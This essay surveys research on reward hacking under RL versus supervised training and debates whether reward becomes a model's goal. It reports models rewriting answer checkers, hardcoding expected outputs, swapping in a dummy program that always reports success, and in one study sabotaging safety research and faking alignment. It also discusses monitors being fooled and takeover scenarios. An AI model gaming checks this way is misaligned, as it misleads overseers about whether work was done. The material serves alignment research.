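The argument fits the two differences that Dai settled on: a supervised loss is usually simpler and harder to hack, and supervised learning does not explore. Comparing a predicted word with the next word in a text gives a model fewer ways to cheat than running its code against a set of tests. From the lack of exploration, Dai infers that hacking in supervised learning has to come from a model that already cares about its loss, whereas RL training can produce hacking even in a model with no such aim. Dai adds that developers perhaps shouldn't rely on a simple loss for safety.

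The second premise depends heavily on how often a model tries the hack by chance. If the chance is one in a million per attempt, the probability that the hack appears at least once in 100,000 attempts is about 10%. If the chance is 1.2%, the probability is 70% in just 100 attempts.

### How models find hacks

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a task in which cheating is easy to measure. The model can edit two files, one with an arithmetic puzzle and one with the code that checks the solution, and it earns a reward if the check passes. The experimenters separately determine whether the solution is right, so they can count every wrong solution that earned a reward.

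Only two of the eight chat models trained on this task with RL learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle, even though exploiting the loophole took only one file edit. The second premise therefore does not hold for every model trained on a flawed reward.

Other experimenters have had to help their models find hacks. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models on programming problems with three known loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them in most runs. When the models instead learned about the loopholes beforehand from about 70,000 synthetic documents, the two Olmo models went on to hack but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

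In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large open models, GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, on varied programming tasks ordered to encourage exploration. They gave no hints, and both models still found hacks fairly easily. In tasks designed to have no universal loophole, GPT-OSS learned to replace the computer's command-line program with a dummy that always reported success.

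Exploration can now involve reasoning as well as random trial and error. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, older systems found hacks by accident, while recent models often reason about how they will be evaluated and then cheat on purpose. Reasoning makes hacks easier to find during RL, but it also lets a model find them after training.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave finished models multi-step computer tasks that they could complete honestly or by taking shortcuts, such as reading a file that contained the answers. DeepSeek-V3, which its developer had trained mainly with supervised learning after pretraining, took a shortcut in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which has the same architecture and pretraining but was trained with RL directly after pretraining, did so in 13.9%.

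This comparison is suggestive, but the two models differ in all of their training after pretraining, as Thaman acknowledges. R1-Zero had no supervised stage to teach it ordinary good behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of the 13 models, 0%, and Anthropic also uses RL. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from exploration.

### How RL amplifies a rare hack

The third premise has much stronger support. Suppose a model solves a problem honestly with probability p, and also has a rare hack that always earns a reward of 1. If the baseline is the average reward, the hack's advantage is about 1 − p, which is 0.1 on a problem the model solves 90% of the time and 1 on a problem it never solves. An honest success has the same advantage as the hack, so where honest successes are common, they become more likely much faster than the hack. Where the model never succeeds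 honestly, RL can reinforce only the hack. The model uses the same network for every problem, so a hack learned on hard problems can then spread to easier ones.

In their second experiment, Khalifa and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write 16,000 solutions to the puzzles and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. About 1.2% of these were hacks, because o4-mini occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. They then used these solutions for supervised training of models that had not learned to cheat through RL alone.

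After supervised training, the models still rarely cheated. RL changed this within 100 updates, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated on 96% of puzzles. Some models stopped producing correct solutions they could previously find. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the supervised data and repeated the same RL, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of puzzles honestly, the best result in any version of the experiment.

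Supervised learning roughly preserved the low rate of cheating in its data, while RL made cheating the model's main strategy, as the selection account predicts. But the fourth premise fits these results poorly, because supervised learning supplied the hack that RL had failed to find. The supervised data contained hacks because the experimenters had selected solutions using the same flawed check that later provided the reward. Developers often select training data this way.

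The examples also affected how the model cheated. A model that discovered cheating through RL alone changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. The Qwen model that had first seen o4-mini's hacks almost always rewrote the check to accept anything.

Susceptibility varied by model. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to cheat, even after seeing the examples. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B cheated less than 20% of the time after training on the original data, but about 80% of the time when hacks made up 5% or more of a smaller dataset.

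Cheating also spread to other tasks. On a standard programming test, the share of apparently successful solutions that relied on cheating rose from 4% to 41% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B after both stages of training. In Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after supervised training and 17% after RL. The models cheated differently than they had in training, by writing the expected outputs directly into their code.

### Supervised training can also teach cheating

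In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues used supervised learning to fine-tune models on toy conversations in which an assistant games the way its work is judged. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, the models then cheated in tasks they had not seen, including more realistic ones. A model can therefore learn a general tendency to cheat without exploration. But the result does not count against Dai's claim about discovery, because people had put the hacks in the data.

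*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes a more surprising case, in which none of the training answers cheated. The experimenters gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems, each with one incorrect test, so that only a program with a special case for that test could pass everything. They told the model to pass the tests even if this meant adding special cases, and it did so 28% of the time. They discarded every solution that cheated and checked the rest by hand, which left 146 honest ones. They then removed the instruction to cheat from the prompts and fine-tuned the original model on these solutions.

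The fine-tuned model cheated significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the experimenters left the instruction in the training prompts, cheating fell. The reasoning before each answer probably caused the increase. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them, even though the model then wrote an honest program. Without the instruction in the prompts, the model learned to think about passing tests when nobody had asked it to.

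The effect depended on how often the model cheated before training. The same data increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. The experimenters did not run the most direct test of their explanation, which would have been to train on the programs without the reasoning. They also doubt that this mechanism is why current leading models cheat. Still, the experiment shows that supervised learning can increase cheating without exploration or mistakes in the labels.

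Forum users have asked why a model that imitates an RL-trained policy would be any safer than the policy itself, and these results bear on that question. One advantage of imitation is that it trains the model to match the teacher's rate of cheating, whereas further RL could raise that rate. But imitation does not remove what the teacher has already learned, and filtering the teacher's answers may not remove it either.

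Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made a teacher model misaligned by fine-tuning it on harmful answers, then used it to train a student, a fresh copy of the original model, on harmless prompts. The student also became misaligned, and more so with on-policy distillation, where it trains on its own text, than with supervised training on the teacher's answers.

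A student can therefore inherit misalignment without reading anything the teacher wrote. The teacher in this experiment had learned from supervised examples, so the result does not show what happens when RL produces the misalignment. However, Askin and colleagues cite a study of reward hacking in which filtering out the hacking episodes did not remove the misalignment that followed. They also found that an aligned teacher could restore a misaligned student's alignment.

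### Does the label or the constraint matter?

One answer in a forum thread argued that risk depends less on whether training is called "RL" than on how tightly it constrains the solution. The answer compared two ways of training a two-legged robot to climb a mountain 15 kilometres away. One rewards the robot only for reaching the summit, while the other rewards the correct placement of every toe at every step. Both are RL, but the first would reward any method of reaching the summit, including exploiting a bug in the physics simulation that launches the robot across the world. The second leaves little room for anything except walking, and a trainer could even design rewards that reproduce the gradients of supervised learning.

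The answer's author also thought that practical RL is closer to the constrained end than people fear. If a reward is very rare and nothing else guides the search, the model will almost never earn it, so training will fail before it produces anything dangerous. Another participant replied that a system can have enough guidance to learn and still find strategies that nobody anticipated. They gave the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Someone who reads its source code can predict that it will probably win at chess, but not how it will win. The answer's author agreed that such methods would be more worrying in open-ended environments.

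A KL penalty is one way to constrain RL on language models, but its effect depends on its strength. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem honestly and starts with a 1 in 100,000 chance of hacking it. Hacking earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. By the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the chance of hacking rises to 0.05% with a penalty strength of 0.25, and to 99.98% with a strength of 0.05.

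Golechha and colleagues used penalties of 0.005 and 0.02, with a reward of 4 for passing the tests, and their models still learned to hack in most runs. With the higher penalty, a model more often wrote reasoning that appeared to solve the problem honestly and then hacked it. The penalty may have kept the reasoning close to the original model's style without preventing the hack.

A different constraint worked much better in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026). The experimenters trained a model on programming tasks in which an empty definition could earn as much reward as a correct solution. After ordinary RL, the model exploited this 53.6% of the time even when its prompt forbade it. They then added a penalty for writing anything that the original model, in its usual role as an assistant, would rarely have written. Hacking fell to almost zero under all four prompts tested, and the model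 kept most of its gain in accuracy.

In the second run, the model still explored and the reward had the same flaw. This supports the view that the amount of constraint matters more than whether the method counts as RL. But the penalty applies to anything the original model would rarely do, including a brilliant and honest solution, so it probably hurts performance most on tasks where developers use RL to find strategies the model does not already have.

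### Online and offline learning

Another objection, raised by a forum participant, is that the danger comes from online learning rather than RL. In online learning, a model gathers new data by acting, whereas offline RL learns from a fixed set of recordings. In a well-known case of reward hacking that came from online learning, an agent in a boat-racing game circled endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the race. The participant also pointed out that offline RL can work surprisingly well even with the wrong reward.

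In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents on recordings of simulated robot tasks. One task was to make a one-legged robot hop forward without falling. The researchers replaced the true rewards in the recordings with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On several datasets, the agents still learned to hop well, often better than agents that imitated the recordings and occasionally better than agents trained on the true reward.

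Offline RL algorithms are usually pessimistic, meaning they assume a bad outcome for any action the recordings do not cover. An agent trained this way therefore tries to stay in familiar situations for as long as possible. The recordings ended whenever the robot fell, so the longest ones showed the best hopping. The agent could stay in familiar situations only if it kept hopping, whatever the reward.

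When the recordings lacked this helpful pattern, the robustness disappeared. In a running task where every recording had the same length, agents with the wrong reward mostly did no better than imitation. They also did worse with recordings from a varied mix of policies, because these contained many ways to avoid unfamiliar situations without doing the task well. Li and colleagues warn that the pattern in the data could also prevent even the correct reward from producing the right behaviour.

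Offline learning is therefore only as safe as its data. o4-mini's puzzle solutions were offline data, and training on them taught other models to cheat. Another forum participant objected that an agent that avoids everything outside its recordings will not develop the new abilities developers want from RL. The reply was that the hopping agents had learned something new, because they kept going even though many of the recordings ended in a fall. But this is a fairly modest extension of the data.

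This objection is close to Dai's position, because online learning mainly adds exploration, which is Dai's second difference. Dividing methods into online and offline puts offline RL in the safer group, but it does not show that exploration is harmless.

### From cheating to wider misalignment

Cheating on programming tests may lead to wider misbehavior, because training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in many others. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after supervised training on insecure code led models to give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

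In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that both supervised learning and RL caused broad misalignment on 44 test prompts. For supervised learning, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 questions with incorrect answers, on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. For RL, they trained o3-mini with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers.

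In RL, models without earlier safety training became much more misaligned than models with it, whereas in supervised learning, safety training made little difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model's behaviour matters more in RL because the model writes its own training data. They also point out that a single number per answer was enough to cause broad misalignment, although it carries far less information than a written answer. They infer that misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

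In these cases the grader deliberately rewarded bad advice, so the models had not discovered a loophole. The best-known study of misalignment from loopholes is Anthropic's 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The company trained models on programming tasks from its own RL training, after using prompts or synthetic documents to tell them about possible hacks. Models that learned to hack also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned. Anthropic could prevent this wider misalignment by stopping the hacking, using more varied safety training, or telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable, a method known as inoculation prompting.

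*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B. The experiment used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and the prompt described the available hacks. After 24 updates, the models that had learned to hack did so nearly every time. Their average misalignment scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs, clearly higher than those of models trained on a version without loopholes. Models trained with inoculation prompting also learned to hack, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that never learned to.

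Inoculation prompting matters for the comparison between RL and supervised learning because it leaves the reward unchanged. Two models can earn the same reward for the same hack but generalise differently because of one sentence in the prompt. Neither the reward nor the noise in the gradient explains this difference.

Taken together, experiments on reward hacking and emergent misalignment have given mixed results:

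| Study | Training | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Reward hacking on real programming tasks | Not broad, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |
| Jose and Stastny | RL with hints about hacks | Clear increase in Llama-3.3-70B |
| Golechha and colleagues | RL with hints or synthetic documents | Inconsistent; 4% to 15% in the worst runs |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | RL without hints | Almost none in GPT-OSS-120b or Kimi K2.5 |
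| Yudelson and Ivanov | Supervised training that replicated Betley and colleagues | Present in both models |

The last two rows come closest to a direct comparison, and they point against the argument about exploration. The same two models became broadly misaligned after supervised training but not after RL, even though RL had taught them to cheat often. Yudelson and Ivanov tried to provoke misalignment by adding a prompt that called hacking profoundly unsafe. The models hacked anyway, but the prompt had almost no effect outside the training tasks.

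The comparison is imperfect because one method used insecure code and the other used hacks that the models had found themselves. Yudelson and Ivanov also acknowledge that their RL may have been too weak, and that hints or synthetic documents may help a model associate hacking with bad character. But the result fits the earlier finding that RL tends to change a model less outside the trained task. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) offers similar evidence. When given an inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 11.7% of the time after training on its own responses, compared with 21.8% after training on another model's.

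Published results may also overstate how often hacking leads to wider misalignment. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post reported that several private, unpublished attempts to cause such misalignment through RL had failed.

### What it costs to avoid RL

One forum participant argued that developers should not necessarily avoid RL even if it is more likely to produce a model that cheats, because without it they might need a much smarter, and so riskier, model to do the same work. The participant added that developers would still have to teach the smarter model some of the worrying things that RL teaches, such as how to act competently as an agent, because useful work requires them.

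The same participant suggested cutting only the kinds of RL that add the most danger for the least usefulness. Rewarding a model purely for results can teach it to exploit the scoring system, or to use strategies that people do not understand. Having people read and rate a whole attempt seemed less worrying to the participant, although it can still encourage flattery or occasional lying. The argument depends on how much usefulness RL adds and how quickly risk grows with intelligence, and the participant did not estimate either.

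In the puzzle experiment, developers could have prevented cheating without giving up RL. Removing the hacks from the supervised data was enough, and it gave the highest rate of honest success. Penalising hacks during RL also worked. Every hack in that task involved changing a file, so developers needed only a program that detected file changes. Thaman reduced cheating in finished models by 88%, without lowering their success rate, by closing off shortcuts in the test environment. These fixes require developers to know what a hack looks like, which is harder when a model can find hacks they have not thought of.

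## Credit assignment and whether reward produces goals

A model that cheats on its tests has learned to do what earned reward in training, but it isn't necessarily trying to get reward. It might only have a habit of rewriting the file that checks its answers, and might keep doing so after the rewards stop. A model that pursued reward as a goal would look for whatever currently produced reward, including methods that training had never reinforced. Such a model would be harder to contain, and arguments for avoiding RL often assume that training on reward produces this kind of model.

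### Turner's argument

Alex Turner rejects this assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target*. The essay defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A cleaning robot would meet this definition if it chose to press its own reward button instead of picking up the rubbish.

The argument rests on how reward enters the update. In REINFORCE, one episode changes the model's parameters by

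learning rate × reward × ∇log π(actions taken).

A reward of 2 with a learning rate of 0.01 gives the same update as a reward of 1 with a learning rate of 0.02. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, therefore treats reward as a multiplier on the learning rate. On this view, there is no more reason to expect a model to want a high reward than to expect it to want a high learning rate. The comparison is a little loose, because rewards differ between episodes and a negative reward reverses the update, but reward still affects the model only through the update.

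Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot's network is presumably computing things about rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens those computations. Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates. It has never acted to get the button pressed, so training has not strengthened any tendency to do so. It might even avoid pressing the button, because that would train it to press again, and it would then put away less rubbish.

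One objection is that training selects policies with high reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, then training also selects for approaching red objects. The rewards alone do not determine whether the robot will pursue the goal or red objects elsewhere. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce people whose main aim is to pass on their genes.

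Theorems also show that certain RL algorithms converge to the policy with the highest possible reward under some conditions. Turner replies that these conditions don't hold in practice. They typically require the agent to try every action at least once, and an agent that did so would soon destroy itself. If the conditions held for people, everyone would eventually seek out a sufficiently rewarding drug, even one on the other side of the world.

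In a note from September 2023, Turner restricts the essay's conclusion to policy-gradient methods without a model of the world, such as REINFORCE and PPO. Turner expects agents to value reward to some secondary degree, and allows that another algorithm might produce true reward optimisers. The essay also leaves open what happens when RL starts from a pretrained language model, which has since become the most important case.

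In the comments, Chris van Merwijk objected that *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an earlier paper van Merwijk co-wrote, had already made the point that a trained model's goal can differ from its training objective. Turner replied that the essay also claims that a reward function does not describe how good an outcome is, so calling it an objective is misleading. Turner draws a similar lesson about the loss in supervised learning, which also changes the network without necessarily becoming its goal, so the argument so far applies to both methods.

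### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an early developer of RL from human feedback, argued in a reply to *Reward is not the optimization target* that a model that understands the world well will tend to do better by choosing actions it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task. He concluded that gradient descent should tend to find the reward-seeking policy.

This reply is not specific to RL. If one model has a lower loss than another, that is a strong reason to expect gradient descent to find the model with the lower loss, whatever produced the loss. Christiano compared the case with GPT-3, which began with random parameters and came to use the meanings of words. That would be hard to explain if gradient descent could not find new and better ways of thinking.

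Turner answered that supervised learning is different because it provides exact gradients towards the desired output, whereas an RL agent learns only from what it tries. In Turner's example, an agent has learned to collect raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, and can now enter a maze that contains a blueberry worth 100. Suppose it enters the maze and gets the blueberry with probability q, and otherwise collects one raspberry. The average reward is then 1 + 99q, and the RL gradient on the logit for entering the maze is 99q(1 − q).

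This gradient is 8.9 at q = 0.1 but only about 0.0001 when q is one in a million, and at that rate a run of 10,000 episodes has only a 1% chance of including a visit to the maze. A supervised trainer who labels the maze as the right choice gets a gradient of 1 − q, which is almost 1 at the smaller q. The dispute over whether reward becomes a goal is therefore partly a dispute over the strong claim. Christiano treats RL as another case of gradient descent on a loss, while Turner's reply depends on RL gradients shrinking when the agent rarely tries something.

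Turner adds that a reflective agent could deliberately keep q low, because it would foresee that eating the blueberry would train it to seek blueberries, which would leave it with fewer raspberries. Another commenter, Jacob Cannell, finds such an agent bizarre, because an agent that can predict its own future updates can also predict a reward of 100, and any sensible planning agent would go and get it. Turner replies that people recognised vices as self-reinforcing long before they knew the brain had reward circuitry. They can both be right, because Cannell is describing an agent that compares predicted rewards when it decides, and Turner is describing one that acts on values it has already learned.

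Ordinary episodes may be a bigger problem than rare rewards like the blueberry. Christiano argued that reward and task completion diverge even in ordinary episodes, unless the trainer takes extraordinary care over the reward. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of a model that learns from human ratings, which can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the rater will score highest. Suppose honest answers average 0.90 and answers chosen for their expected rating average 0.92. If the model already chooses answers for their expected rating a tenth of the time, the gradient towards doing so is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0018. This gradient is tiny, but on average it points the same way in every batch, and the model doesn't have to discover anything unusual first.

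Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain as a learning system, replied that other things may not be equal. Regularisation, which favours some solutions regardless of their reward, could outweigh a small difference in reward. The order of events also matters, because if reward and task completion occur together in the first examples, the agent may come to want the task, the reward or both. An agent that wanted mainly the task, and understood its situation by then, might avoid experiences that would change what it wanted. Richard Ngo agreed that incomplete exploration could leave an agent with other goals before training converged.

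Both sides are mostly predicting what gradient descent will do. *Without specific countermeasures*, an essay on how ordinary training could lead to an AI takeover, suggests a way to test such predictions. An experimenter would first show that a pretrained model can recognise something, such as the colour red, and then reward it for using that ability, for example by approaching red objects. Turner's side would have to predict in advance that the model would do some other specific thing, such as approach purple objects, and be right across many domains.

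The reward hacking experiments come close to this test but don't quite match it. Six of the eight models in the puzzle experiment did not learn to cheat from RL alone, but honest solutions earned the same reward, so they had no reward to gain by cheating on puzzles they could solve. Inoculation prompting gives Turner better support, because models that earned the same reward for the same hack behaved differently elsewhere. Against Turner, recent models often reason openly about how someone will grade their work. Forum readers also pointed to an experiment in which a model behaved in ways it believed reward models would score highly, including ways its training had not rewarded. Pretraining data includes a lot of text about graders and rewards, so a model can form a goal involving them even though the reward never appears in its input.

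### Learning a route without trying it

The blueberry example depends on an agent that must make a choice before it can learn the choice's value. Q-learning relaxes this requirement, as the three-episode example from the forum thread on text-davinci-002 shows. An agent has seen these episodes:

- from state s2 to s3, with a high reward
- from s1 to s4, with a medium reward
- from s1 to s2 to s5, with a low reward

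Let the rewards be 10, 5 and 1. Q-learning computes the value of each choice as its immediate reward plus the highest value available in the next state.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| s2 to s3 | final reward | 10 |
| s2 to s5 | final reward | 1 |
| s1 to s4 | final reward | 5 |
| s1 to s2 | 0 + the larger of 10 and 1 | 10 |

From s1 the agent now goes to s2 and then to s3, although it has never followed that route.

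Two episodes began at s1, with rewards of 5 and 1. If REINFORCE uses their average of 3 as the baseline, the move to s4 gets an advantage of +2 and the move to s2 gets −2, so the first update at s1 makes the best route less likely. At s2, REINFORCE does learn to favour s3. Once the agent picks s3 there half the time, going to s2 is worth 5.5 on average and the exact gradient at s1 reverses, but the agent has to try that route again to learn this. Supervised training on only the episodes with high and medium rewards does no better, because the model learns to go from s1 to s4 and collects 5.

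With enough new episodes, REINFORCE can find the same route as Q-learning, so this is largely a difference in sample efficiency, but it may not remain only that. When the chance of choosing s3 at s2 is below 4/9, going to s2 is worth less than 5, and following even the exact gradient makes the agent less likely to go there. If the agent almost stops visiting s2 before its choices there improve, it can be stuck with the medium reward for the rest of training.

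Q-learning can join the episodes only because two of them pass through the same state. In text generation, the state is the prompt and everything written so far, so once two answers differ by a token, they never share a state again. A table of values could not combine a good opening from one answer with a good ending from another. A neural network might, by treating similar passages alike, but that depends more on how the network generalises than on the update rule. The participant who devised the example was also unsure how much it implied for more complex environments.

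Researchers faced a version of this problem long before language models. *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes classifier systems, which are learning programs built from many small rules. John Holland wanted to reward individual rules and used a fixed scheme, the bucket brigade, to pass credit between them. This was difficult enough to split the field. Kenneth de Jong and Stephanie Smith instead evolved whole sets of rules, selecting each set by its overall performance. Similarly, an RL algorithm that gives one score to a 10,000-token answer reinforces or discourages every step based on that score.

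### Three properties in place of one word

In the same thread, one participant named two features as central to RL. The first is that rewarding a state should make the policy more likely to reach that state in general, by any route. The second is that small differences in reward should be able to produce large differences in behaviour, because the policy collapses onto whatever scores best. The participant rated REINFORCE as about 75% RL by this standard.

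The participant proposed asking separately whether the data are online, whether the method assigns credit by state, and whether it converges to a sharp optimum. For training on a model's own top-rated answers, convergence to a sharp optimum depends on how reviewers choose. Suppose they keep 90% of one type of answer and 80% of another, and the model is repeatedly fitted to the answers they keep. Each round multiplies the ratio between the two types by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, so the ratio grows about tenfold after 20 rounds and about 360-fold after 50. If reviewers instead accept everything above a certain standard, and both types meet it, the ratio doesn't change.

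| Method | Online data | Credit by state | Sharp optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on labels | No | No; each label is its own target | No; the model matches the proportions in the labels |
| Training on a model's own top-rated answers | Only if the trainer keeps collecting new ones | No | Depends on how reviewers choose |
| REINFORCE | Yes | No; one score per episode in the simplest form | Yes |
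| GRPO | Yes, or nearly | No | Yes, though equally good answers tie |
| Actor-critic (a policy with a critic) | Usually | Yes, if the critic's predictions stand in for later rewards | Yes |
| Q-learning | Optional | Yes | Yes |
| Model-based planning | Optional | Yes | Yes, for the reward it predicts |

In any method that uses a KL penalty, the optimal policy no longer puts all its probability on the highest-reward answer, because answers with nearly equal rewards keep nearly their original probability ratio.

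The participant considered any method that assigns credit to individual states to be definitely RL, yet REINFORCE and GRPO usually don't do this when developers apply them to language models. State-level credit is also the property most clearly connected to goals. An agent that has learned which states are valuable can head for one from wherever it is, while credit for whole episodes strengthens particular sequences of actions. But these properties describe training methods, and a large network may learn to work toward a result even if every token in an answer got the same credit.

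### Systems that plan

In his 2024 essay, Turner dismissed as nonsense a passage in *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom held that an RL agent's final goal is to maximise future reward, and expected a sophisticated agent to seize control of its reward signal.

Several commenters on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* thought Turner had applied facts about one kind of algorithm to a passage about another. Bostrom described programs that gradually build an evaluation function, such as a backgammon program that learns how good each position is. One critic also read the passage as describing a system that keeps learning as it acts and maximises long-term consequences. Others replied that policy gradients were hardly new, since REINFORCE dates from 1992 and PPO is a fairly small variation on it. Bostrom could therefore have discussed policy gradients,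 but their age doesn't show that he meant them here.

The objection is strongest for systems that plan. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, trains a network to evaluate positions and then uses tree search to look ahead. Turner argued that even here reward is not the target, because the search relies on the network's learned evaluations. A commenter answered that more search corrects those evaluations. Suppose the network rates a move that wins a bishop at 0.7 and a quieter move at 0.6. If the search finds that taking the bishop leads to a forced loss, the program plays the quieter move, even though the network rated it lower. Programs of this kind also gave up pieces or territory when ahead to make victory safer, because their reward depended only on winning, not on the margin.

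This argument is convincing for board games, where the rules determine exactly who has won. In most other settings, a planner has to predict its reward with a learned model, and more search finds the plans with the highest predicted reward, including those whose reward the model overestimates.

How quickly a system responds to a new source of reward depends on its algorithm. Suppose a second button now gives the cleaning robot a reward of 100. A simple policy trained with REINFORCE doesn't change until the robot happens to press the button. A Q-learning agent also needs some experience of the button, but it can then pass the value back to every state that leads there. A planner can go to the button as soon as it adds the button to its model of the world.

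A language model complicates this ordering, because a policy gradient may train it to reason about consequences in text. It could then read about the button, work out that pressing it earns reward and plan accordingly, all without tree search. One commenter on Turner's 2024 essay suggested that an agent optimised for reward differs from one motivated by reward only in capability, because a capable enough agent will learn a general procedure for getting reward in new situations. A model-based method can also produce a system that pursues something other than reward, if its learned values are wrong.

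Turner had excluded some of these cases. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* sets aside training that deliberately makes an AI agentic and autonomous, and limits one of its main claims to pretraining followed by light RL from human feedback. A commenter described very long RL on the outcomes of varied tasks, with extended reasoning. Turner agreed that this might be dangerous, because training an AI to be agentic may well work, but did not think it would lead to disaster by default.

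By 2026 that set-up had become normal. Developers train frontier models with RL on long chains of reasoning and on multi-step tasks that use software tools, and they sell the results as agents. Bostrom's defenders were therefore right that the systems people worried about would be trained to pursue distant results, but they were less right about the algorithm. The leading companies publish few details, but open recipes such as the one for Olmo 3 still use policy gradients with group comparisons and no tree search. Companies also generally stop updating a model's weights before release, so during use the model learns mainly from the text in its context window. Turner's account of how the updates work still applies to this training, but his reassurance about light RL no longer covers the most important models.

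### Whether powerful AI needs more RL

Byrnes has argued since about 2020 that self-supervised learning, such as next-word training, is too limited to produce powerful AI without RL. In a 2025 discussion of a proposal to align models without RL, Byrnes gave the example of an AI that invents a new kind of business, founds the company and grows it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. If only RL can produce such a system, developers who avoid RL cannot build it.

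A supporter of the proposal described a way to replace any RL run with supervised learning. The developer turns the reward into a test of whether an episode is good enough, labels a large set of episodes as passing or failing, and trains a model on all of them. When using the model, the developer asks only for behaviour that would pass. The supporter expected this model to work as well as the RL version and to be more predictable, because it would stay close to its training data.

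Byrnes questioned where the episodes would come from, since a business plan that nobody has thought of is not in any dataset. Jeff Bezos did not practise on millions of companies before founding Amazon. Byrnes explained this by arguing that the human brain itself uses a form of RL, continually marking ideas as promising or unpromising. Over a lifetime this might cover a billion thoughts, which is far too many to label by hand, and most would make no sense to an outsider. The supporter conceded that recording all of a founder's thoughts was impractical, but replied that RL would need a realistic simulation of a company, its customers and its competitors, which also sounded impractical. Developers might instead build an assistant for chief executives first and collect data from its use.

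Another of Byrnes's examples failed. Byrnes proposed a version of chess in which rooks and bishops can move at most four squares, and asked how anyone could build a superhuman player within a few person-years without RL. Another participant answered that an ordinary pre-2017 chess engine would work. A programmer would change the rules, perhaps lower the rook's value to 3.5 points and the bishop's to 2.5, and leave the search unchanged. Byrnes accepted the correction. Search can sometimes replace learning from reward, at least where the rules are known exactly.

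A commenter on Turner's 2024 essay had predicted nearly the opposite of Byrnes, that imitation would remain the most efficient way to gain new abilities until AI came very close to human level, leaving little for RL to do. Training in 2026 looks more like Byrnes's forecast, since developers rely heavily on RL for reasoning and agentic work. This shows that RL is useful, but it doesn't show that RL is indispensable or confirm Byrnes's wider picture, in which powerful AI learns as the brain does, with a model of the world and continual judgements of its own thoughts. Current systems still begin with next-word training on vast amounts of human text and add policy gradients afterwards.

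Heavier use of RL also weakens one proposed safeguard. Another commenter on the 2024 essay argued that if light RL teaches a model nothing new, a second copy of the pretrained model should be just as competent and could monitor the first for scheming. A critic doubted that this would work, because deceiving can be easier than detecting deception. After heavy RL, the premise fails because the monitored model can do things its pretrained copy cannot.

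In the replay and distillation experiments, a second model copied the gains of an RL run, which limits what Byrnes's argument can establish. Even if Byrnes is right that finding a new strategy requires search, the models that later use the strategy can learn it by imitation.
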